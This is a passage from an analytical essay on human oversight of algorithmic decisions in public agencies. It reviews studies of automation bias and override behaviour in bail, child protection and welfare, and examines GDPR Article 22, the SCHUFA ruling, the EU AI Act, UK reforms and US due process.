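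The trial's results on race are much less certain. When teams did not see the scores, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and the gap disappeared when they did see them. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. The trial was also part of a research programme led by Vaithianathan, who developed the tool, and Putnam-Hornstein. That connection is less likely to have biased the hospital results, because independent doctors made the records and the researchers had chosen most of the measures in advance.

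### Advice as protection from blame

A recommendation can influence an official even if it contains no new information. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, advice to be lenient made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the judges' behaviour changed even though the predictions of risk had not.

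Albright thinks judges who followed the recommendations expected less blame for mistakes, such as releasing a defendant who then commits a crime. This differs from automation bias, because a judge may doubt the advice and still follow it for protection.

The same motive can push judges towards detention. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. Public scrutiny had made the judges follow the algorithm's advice more often, but misconduct rates changed little.

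Earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people rely less blindly on automation when they must account for their decisions. The election result need not contradict this, because voters hear about only some mistakes. A crime by someone on bail may reach the newspapers, but nobody can point to a particular detained defendant who would have behaved well. ICE officers deciding on detention were in a similar position. Scrutiny is more likely to improve decisions if reviewers examine unnecessary detentions as well as releases that went wrong.

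### Advice that fits a stereotype

Officials may also follow advice when it fits a stereotype and reject it when it does not, which researchers call selective adherence. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments that looked for this. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype, whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm.

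The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It was run shortly after the childcare benefit scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. But officials who know discrimination is in the news may also be careful in an experiment without changing what they do at work.

A paper by Albright on bail in Kentucky, as summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that judges overrode ratings of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Because of these overrides, even an algorithm that rated both groups fairly would have led to unequal results.

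The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers correct an AI's discriminatory advice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports the experiment, in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's help. They followed discriminatory advice as often as fair advice.

Reviewers can miss discrimination partly because it is hard to see in a single case. A recommendation to reject one woman's loan application may look reasonable. The bias shows only when someone compares many applications from men and women with similar finances, which a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot do. Agencies therefore need someone to check for patterns across many recommendations, however careful their individual reviewers are.

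### Fast answers and time to think

People judge a prediction partly by how long it took. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies in which 1,928 participants were told how long a prediction had taken and asked how accurate they thought it was. In the third study, participants rated a colleague's slow predictions at 4.85 out of 7 and quick ones at 3.34, but rated an algorithm's slow predictions at 4.69 and quick ones at 4.91.

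The researchers attribute this to how difficult people think the task is. About 80% of participants thought forecasting sales was hard for a person, and a similar share thought it was easy for an algorithm. A person who answers slowly therefore seems to be making an effort, while a slow algorithm seems to be having trouble with an easy task. When told that a particular prediction was very difficult, participants trusted slower answers more.

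Speed had a small effect on trust in algorithms in that study, but it also affected choices about money. In the last study, 200 people each picked three of an algorithm's football predictions and earned five pence for each correct one. The algorithm seemed to take either one to three seconds or eleven to thirteen. People chose a quick prediction 63.5% of the time, even though the researchers had assigned the delays at random and speed was unrelated to accuracy. In another study, people distrusted slow predictions more as they saw more of them. An official who uses a system all day might therefore become more sensitive to its speed than someone trying it once.

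These results suggest that an alert may gain some credibility just by being instant. Yet Park and colleagues (2019) found in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* that a slower algorithm led people to follow good advice more and bad advice somewhat less. One likely reason is that waiting lets people form their own opinion before they see the algorithm's advice.

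The two findings are compatible, because Efendić and colleagues measured how much people trusted advice and Park and colleagues measured whether they trusted the right advice. Suppose a system gives 80 good recommendations and 20 bad ones, and rejecting a bad one always leads to the right decision. With instant answers, an official follows 72 of the good ones and 14 of the bad ones, and makes 78 right decisions. With a delay, the official follows 74 good ones and 8 bad ones, and makes 86 right decisions despite following fewer recommendations overall (82 instead of 86). An agency that judged the system by how often staff accepted its advice would prefer instant answers, even though they led to fewer right decisions.

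A delay helps only if the official can use it to think. Studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely too much on automated advice. An agency could get a similar benefit without slowing the computer by asking staff to record a provisional view before they see the score. The Colorado teams did something close to this by hearing the whole allegation before anyone looked up the score.

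### When overrides are scarce

Staff may also accept advice they believe is wrong because they can afford only so many overrides. A manager may object if they disagree too often, or the better service may have few places. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, worked out mathematically how an official should ration overrides. The official should use one only when:

gain from overriding now ≥ expected value of saving the override for later

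Suppose an official has one override left for two families' cases. In each case, there is a 50% chance that the usual rule gives the best result. Otherwise, an override would improve the result by an average of 10 points on some scale of welfare. Saving the override for the second case is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 points on average. If overriding the first case would gain 4 points, the official should save the override, even though the usual rule gives the first family the wrong service.

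The official's judgement in this example is sound, so more overrides would help the family but training would not. The model also shows that officials should be more patient when a few cases stand to gain enormously than when most stand to gain about the same. A case might gain enormously if, for example, housing would protect someone from immediate danger.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St Louis, where caseworkers place people in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. When people moved out of one service, caseworkers departed from the usual pattern more often to fill the free places. These departures were most common on Mondays and early in the financial year.

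The study is only indirect evidence about algorithms, because the caseworkers did not see a computer's recommendation and the researchers inferred the usual rule from past decisions. Staff schedules could also explain the Monday peak. Still, the study gives a good reason not to read a low override rate as agreement, since staff may regularly disagree with a system but have nowhere else to send people.

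### From the experiments to an officer's desk

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what people knew. Allegheny's call workers and Colorado's teams had information that the tool lacked or had got wrong, and they knew roughly which information that was. Most of the bail judges also had extra information but used it badly. In an experiment with professional radiologists, cited by Angelova and colleagues, an algorithm's predictions improved accuracy on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information. Giving officials more facts therefore helps only if the facts are relevant and the officials know how much weight to give them.

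Feedback could teach officials which of their hunches are good, but they often get so little that they can work for years without finding out. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Allegheny's call workers did not learn what happened to the families after a decision. Judges hear when someone on bail is arrested, but they never see how a person they detained would have behaved if released.

The type of question also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that much of the research on automation bias comes from aircraft cockpits and medical diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Research on distrust of algorithms comes mostly from forecasting, where even the best prediction will sometimes fail. Checking a face match is closer to diagnosis and judging a fraud score is closer to forecasting, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

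Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of one change, such as a ten-second delay, but their participants usually have no caseload, no supervisor and little to lose. The field studies examine decisions with real consequences, but the people making them had more time than many real-time systems allow. None of these studies tested people who had only seconds to decide, although the Colorado teams finished about three-quarters of their discussions in under 15 minutes, which is quick for a decision about a child's safety.

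An agency can find out how its own staff behave by withholding the score in randomly chosen cases and comparing what happens later, as in the Colorado study. This would work for benefit claims or passenger screening as long as officials would examine the case anyway, but not for live facial recognition, because without the alert the officer would have no reason to notice the person.

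## Legal duties to keep a human in the decision

A 1995 EU directive already restricted fully automated decisions, and the current rules have applied since 2018. The legal test is whether a person took part in the decision, so an official can meet it even if their involvement makes every decision worse. The studies of bail and child protection tested whether the person improved the decision.

### When a decision is solely automated

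Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article describes a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, but in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU interpreted it as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

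The prohibition has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that are authorised by a law that provides safeguards. Public agencies mostly need the third exception, and the GDPR's preamble lists monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as purposes such a law may serve. According to the CJEU, the law's safeguards must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision.

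Article 22 may not cover a decision if an official takes part beforehand. For decisions it does cover, human intervention afterwards is a safeguard. A claimant whose file an official has examined, even carelessly, may therefore lose the right to demand a proper examination later.

When police process data to fight crime, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead. It prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect someone, unless a law authorises them. The person's consent cannot replace that authorisation. Human intervention is the only safeguard the article itself guarantees.

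European regulators wrote in 2018 that a token human gesture does not take a decision outside Article 22. The person reviewing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. But whether a decision is fully or partly automated does not determine whether it is harmful. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) observes in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that many risks of discrimination are similar in both cases, because people may follow a computer's advice blindly or to reduce their own responsibility.

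### When a score is the decision

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having someone else act on its scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay loans. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court called OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the decisions.

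A German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant's credit score was too low. The CJEU held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because the bank usually lacked the necessary information and the agency that produced it could say it had decided nothing.

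Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how the banks behaved. The same score might be only advice if a bank's staff often departed from it. An article on Mondaq adds that the staff's involvement would have to rest on real deliberation.

To apply this test to welfare, suppose a benefit office gives each claim a fraud score, and caseworkers decide whether to stop the payment. They stop 950 of the 1,000 claims above the threshold. This resembles what the banks did, but the caseworkers might have stopped most of these claims without the score. The office could find out by hiding the score in randomly chosen cases:

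influence of the score = share stopped when staff see it − share stopped when it is hidden

If caseworkers stop 95% of high-scoring claims when they see the score and 90% when they do not, the score has little influence. If they stop only 40% without seeing it, the score raises the rate by 55 percentage points, and the office would struggle to deny that it draws strongly on the score. The CJEU did not require such an experiment, and a court might accept the 95% rate alone as sufficient evidence of this.

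The office could argue that its case differs from SCHUFA, which involved two organisations, because the office calculates its own scores and can explain them. That weakens the argument about a gap in protection, but the CJEU also relied on a broad meaning of "decision", which would still apply. If the office lost, it could continue only under a law that authorised the scoring and protected claimants, so the legislature would decide whether to allow fraud scores.

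Caseworkers at a second, more careful office might stop only 30% of the flagged claims but withhold every flagged payment until they finish checking. They make the final decisions, but the score alone determines who goes without money during the check. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* argues that algorithmic flagging can be significant when it alters a person's standing in a system and future access to opportunities. By that reasoning, withholding the money could itself be a solely automated decision. The office would have a better defence if it kept paying during the check.

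The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be framed as a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text among governments appeared to drop the change. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 but still had to negotiate the final text.

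### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, including many that assess benefit claims or the risk a traveller poses, or identify people remotely by their faces. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, designers must make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

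They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since people can know about a bias and still have it. The article sets no maximum caseload and no minimum time for a decision, although both affect whether an official can use the power to override.

Some systems on the Act's high-risk list are exempt from its duties because they only prepare a human assessment. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The welfare fraud score would therefore probably be covered regardless of how much caseworkers relied on it. Software that only follows rules written by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI, so the Act would probably not have applied to Robodebt.

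The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the system's output, including those an official takes, so it could help people whom Article 22 does not protect. National and EU laws can restrict this right.

The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The current dates are:

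| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Limits on police use of real-time biometric identification in public |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as benefits, policing and border control |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities were already using |

An agency that introduces a fraud score in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied, unless the agency significantly changed the score's design. Large EU databases such as the Entry/Exit System have a separate timetable. Parliament and the governments did not postpone Article 86, but it may be of little use before December 2027, when the high-risk classification it depends on starts to apply.

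### Two people for each face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This catches many more false matches than one check does, as long as the two people judge independently. The protection shrinks if the second person sees the first person's answer:

false matches accepted = share the first accepts × share of those the second accepts

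If the first reviewer accepts 30% of false matches and the second accepts 80% of those, 24% get through, not much less than the 30% with one reviewer. According to the Act's preamble, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, it could be enough for the system to record the separate checks automatically. Such a log would show that two people pressed a button, but not that both examined the photographs. A second check also loses some correct matches. If each reviewer accepts 90% of correct matches, the pair will accept 81%.

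However, EU or national lawmakers can remove the requirement for two checks in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A lone guard at a small crossing may have no colleague to ask, and a suspect can disappear while officers wait for a second opinion. But the exception can apply even when a case is not urgent, and it covers the uses in which a wrong match is most likely to lead to arrest or refusal of entry.

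### Real-time identification in public

The AI Act also prohibits police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists them as searching for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in serious crimes. For the third, the offence must be listed in the Act and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police cannot avoid the rules by adding a short delay to the software. The prohibition does not cover private companies looking for thieves for their own purposes.

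Each country must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, and only if the use is necessary and limited in time, place and the people sought. In an emergency, police may start first but must request approval within 24 hours. If they do not get it, they must stop and delete the data and results. Police may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect solely on a match.

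The Metropolitan Police could not run its usual operations under the EU's rules, because a senior police officer approves the operations and the watchlists include people suspected of ordinary theft, which is not on the EU's list. In *Bridges* and *Thompson*, British judges asked mainly whether police policy left officers too much discretion. The EU's rule requires someone outside the police to decide whether a search is justified, at a stage when there is usually time to deliberate, but it does not help the officer in the street tell two faces apart.

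### How Britain changed the rule

Britain kept its own copy of Article 22 after leaving the EU, until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. The old rule prohibited significant decisions by computer alone unless one of three exceptions applied, while the new one allows them on almost any lawful basis. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter conditions still apply if a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records or biometric data that identify someone.

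For most other data, the law now guarantees human involvement only after the decision and only to people who ask. This matters less for benefits, where legislation from 1998 already allowed computers to make many decisions, than for organisations that had no such authority. The Act has parallel rules for the police, who can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, a person must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

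A decision is solely automated under the Act if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify in regulations which arrangements count as meaningful, and could use this power to require proper checks or to approve cursory ones.

Under the ICO's guidance on AI, reviewers must actively check a recommendation rather than apply it routinely. They need the authority and competence to reject it, and should weigh all the available information and any other relevant factors. An adviser at a Polish job centre whose manager forbade overrides would fail this test. An official who decides on a flagged Universal Credit advance without seeing the score would probably pass, although the model would still have determined who had to wait.

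These criteria describe the conditions for judgement but cannot ensure that the judgement is good. American bail judges had the authority to reject an algorithm's recommendation and considered facts it lacked, yet most of those who overrode it did worse than the algorithm. To know whether human involvement was worth having, a regulator would also need to see its results.

### Notice and hearings in the United States

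American federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22. The Constitution forbids the government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to be heard. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before the government stopped someone's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that the government could stop disability benefits before a full hearing. The Court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost.

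Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that software was weakening procedural protections. American law traditionally separates general rules, which the public can comment on, from decisions about individuals, who can have a hearing. Programmers who translate a policy into code may change the rule without public comment or a hearing. In Colorado, they put more than 900 incorrect rules into the public benefits system. Claimants may also receive notices that do not explain the decision, and hearing officers may trust the computer too much.

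Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the rules they applied in each case, and that hearing officers explain in detail why they relied on a computer's decision. Citron also wanted agencies to test their software, publish its code, and avoid automating policies that require discretion. In Dedyaev's summary, automation erodes procedural safeguards by default, so agencies have to design them back in.

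Citron also thought the cost of safeguards is easier to justify when one program decides many cases. Paying an expert $20,000 to examine the code would seem excessive for one hearing over a $1,000 loss. But if the same faulty rule has cost 500 other people $1,000 each, the examination could put right losses of $501,000.

Unlike Article 22, a hearing lets a claimant challenge a bad decision without first proving that no human took part. But it offers little to someone whom police stop after a false gunshot alert, because the stop is over before any hearing could begin. The law on searches and seizures is more relevant to that person than the law on benefits.

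### Does the human protect people or the system?

In a 2022 article, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required meaningful human involvement. Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what such policies require, and that the policies legitimise flawed tools by letting agencies point to the human as a safeguard. Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then have a say before the agency goes ahead.

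The claim about ability is too sweeping if it means oversight never works. Allegheny's call workers compensated for many scores that were too low, and Colorado's child protection teams seem to have made better decisions with a score than without. The claim about legitimacy is harder to answer. In C-817/19, the CJEU relied on human review when it upheld the screening of every passenger, although it had little evidence of how well reviewers worked. Green's proposal would have required that evidence first.

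Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price accept that adding a person can make a system worse. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they argue that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human is for. The person might be there to correct errors, take over if the system fails, give reasons, treat someone with respect, accept responsibility or slow the process down. These roles need different conditions. An official who corrects errors needs independent information, while one who slows the process down needs permission to miss a target, and one person may be unable to do both.

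This explains some failures better than a general distrust of oversight does. The safety staff in Baltimore County corrected the error, as their job required, but nobody was responsible for making sure the correction reached the police. Their employer could fix that with a better procedure. Defining the role helps less if nobody could perform it, such as when an official must verify a prediction about a visitor's future conduct.

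Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure despite having had little control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, but they also had to take over suddenly from automation that normally flew the plane.

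An inquiry into a false alert should therefore examine who designed the official's task as well as what the official did, without excusing carelessness. The research on bail also found that judges may follow a recommendation to protect themselves from blame. An operator can thus be blamed for a system's failure in one case and use the system as an excuse in another.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq argues that the usual reasons for a general right to a human decision, such as accuracy, participation and dignity, are insufficient. Human decision-makers can be biased, and their reasoning can be as hard to inspect as software. Huq prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision that respects due process, privacy and equality.

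Huq's view is persuasive if the alternative is a judge whose asylum decisions depend mostly on temperament. But calibration is measured across many decisions. If a system gives 1,000 claimants a 20% risk of fraud and 200 turn out to be fraudulent, it is well calibrated, even though the other 800 are honest. Each of those 800 needs a way to show that they are honest. A human hearing is one way, and a computer that accepted and properly used new evidence might sometimes be another.

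In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that agencies can use machine learning within established principles of American law. In their view, the algorithm is a tool and has not taken over the government's authority, because officials still choose the goal. The balancing test from *Mathews* may even favour an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes. In a later article on transparency, they argue that agencies can justify a system by explaining its purpose, its design and the tests that show it works, without revealing everything inside it.

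This is a demanding standard. Robodebt and the first Dutch childcare model would have failed it, because the agencies using them had no adequate evidence that they worked. Evidence that a system is right 98% of the time would meet the standard and justify using the system, but it would not explain to people in the other 2% of cases why they lost their money. Citron's audit trail would help them find out, provided the system applied rules a person could follow.

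Green reaches a different conclusion from Coglianese and Lehr, but all three want evidence before an agency relies on a system. Green differs from the other two on how willing agencies will be to produce that evidence honestly, and on how far good average results can make up for the lack of individual judgement.

### Comparing the remedies

Keeping a person in the decision is only one way to prevent mistakes or put them right. The main alternatives work at different stages:

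| Remedy | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Finds errors that would affect many people | The agency can ignore the result |
| Logging overrides | Shows which recommendations staff reject | Misses bad advice that staff accept |
| Giving reasons | Helps people spot errors in their own case | The reasons may be vague or incomplete |
| Delay before action | Lets people object before they are harmed | Can be dangerous in an emergency |
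| Appeal | Corrects individual decisions | Many people never appeal |
| Prohibition | Prevents harm that no check can reliably remove | Gives up the system's benefits |

An appeal may be fair to everyone who uses it and still correct few mistakes:

share of mistakes corrected = share of affected people who appeal × share of them who succeed

Suppose an agency wrongly stops 1,000 payments. If 10% of the claimants appeal and 70% of those succeed, appeals correct 70 errors. If the agency had tested the system before launch and removed a rule that caused half of the errors, it would have prevented 500 without anyone having to appeal. An appeal can correct as many errors only if the agency applies the result to everyone in the same position, as the change in the regulations after *Johnson* was meant to do.

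Giving reasons and delaying the decision's effect work best together, because claimants need to know what evidence to send and need time to challenge the decision before their payments stop. The agency must also decide who bears the cost of the delay. Dedyaev reports that a homelessness prevention system in Los Angeles County deliberately places the cost of errors on the state. A benefit office could do the same by continuing payments during a dispute, but it would lose some money to people who were not entitled to it.

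A delay is much harder to justify after a report of a gunman. In such cases, testing, a reliable way to cancel alarms, and compensation for people who are harmed are more useful than a right to object in advance. Face matches are an intermediate case, because officers may have only seconds to stop someone but can take longer before arresting them.

Logs of overrides are easy to keep, but an agency also needs to recheck some of the recommendations that staff accepted. Suppose staff accept 20,000 recommendations, and a recheck of a random sample finds that 5% were wrong. About 1,000 people would have been affected by errors that do not appear in the override log.

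A ban makes sense when an error would be serious and nobody could detect it in time, or when a use would be wrong even if it were accurate. The AI Act's limits on real-time identification rest partly on the second reason, because people may avoid a protest if they expect cameras to identify them. A ban can also be conditional. The court in *SyRI* struck down a law that gave people too few ways to check the system, but left the government free to write a better one.
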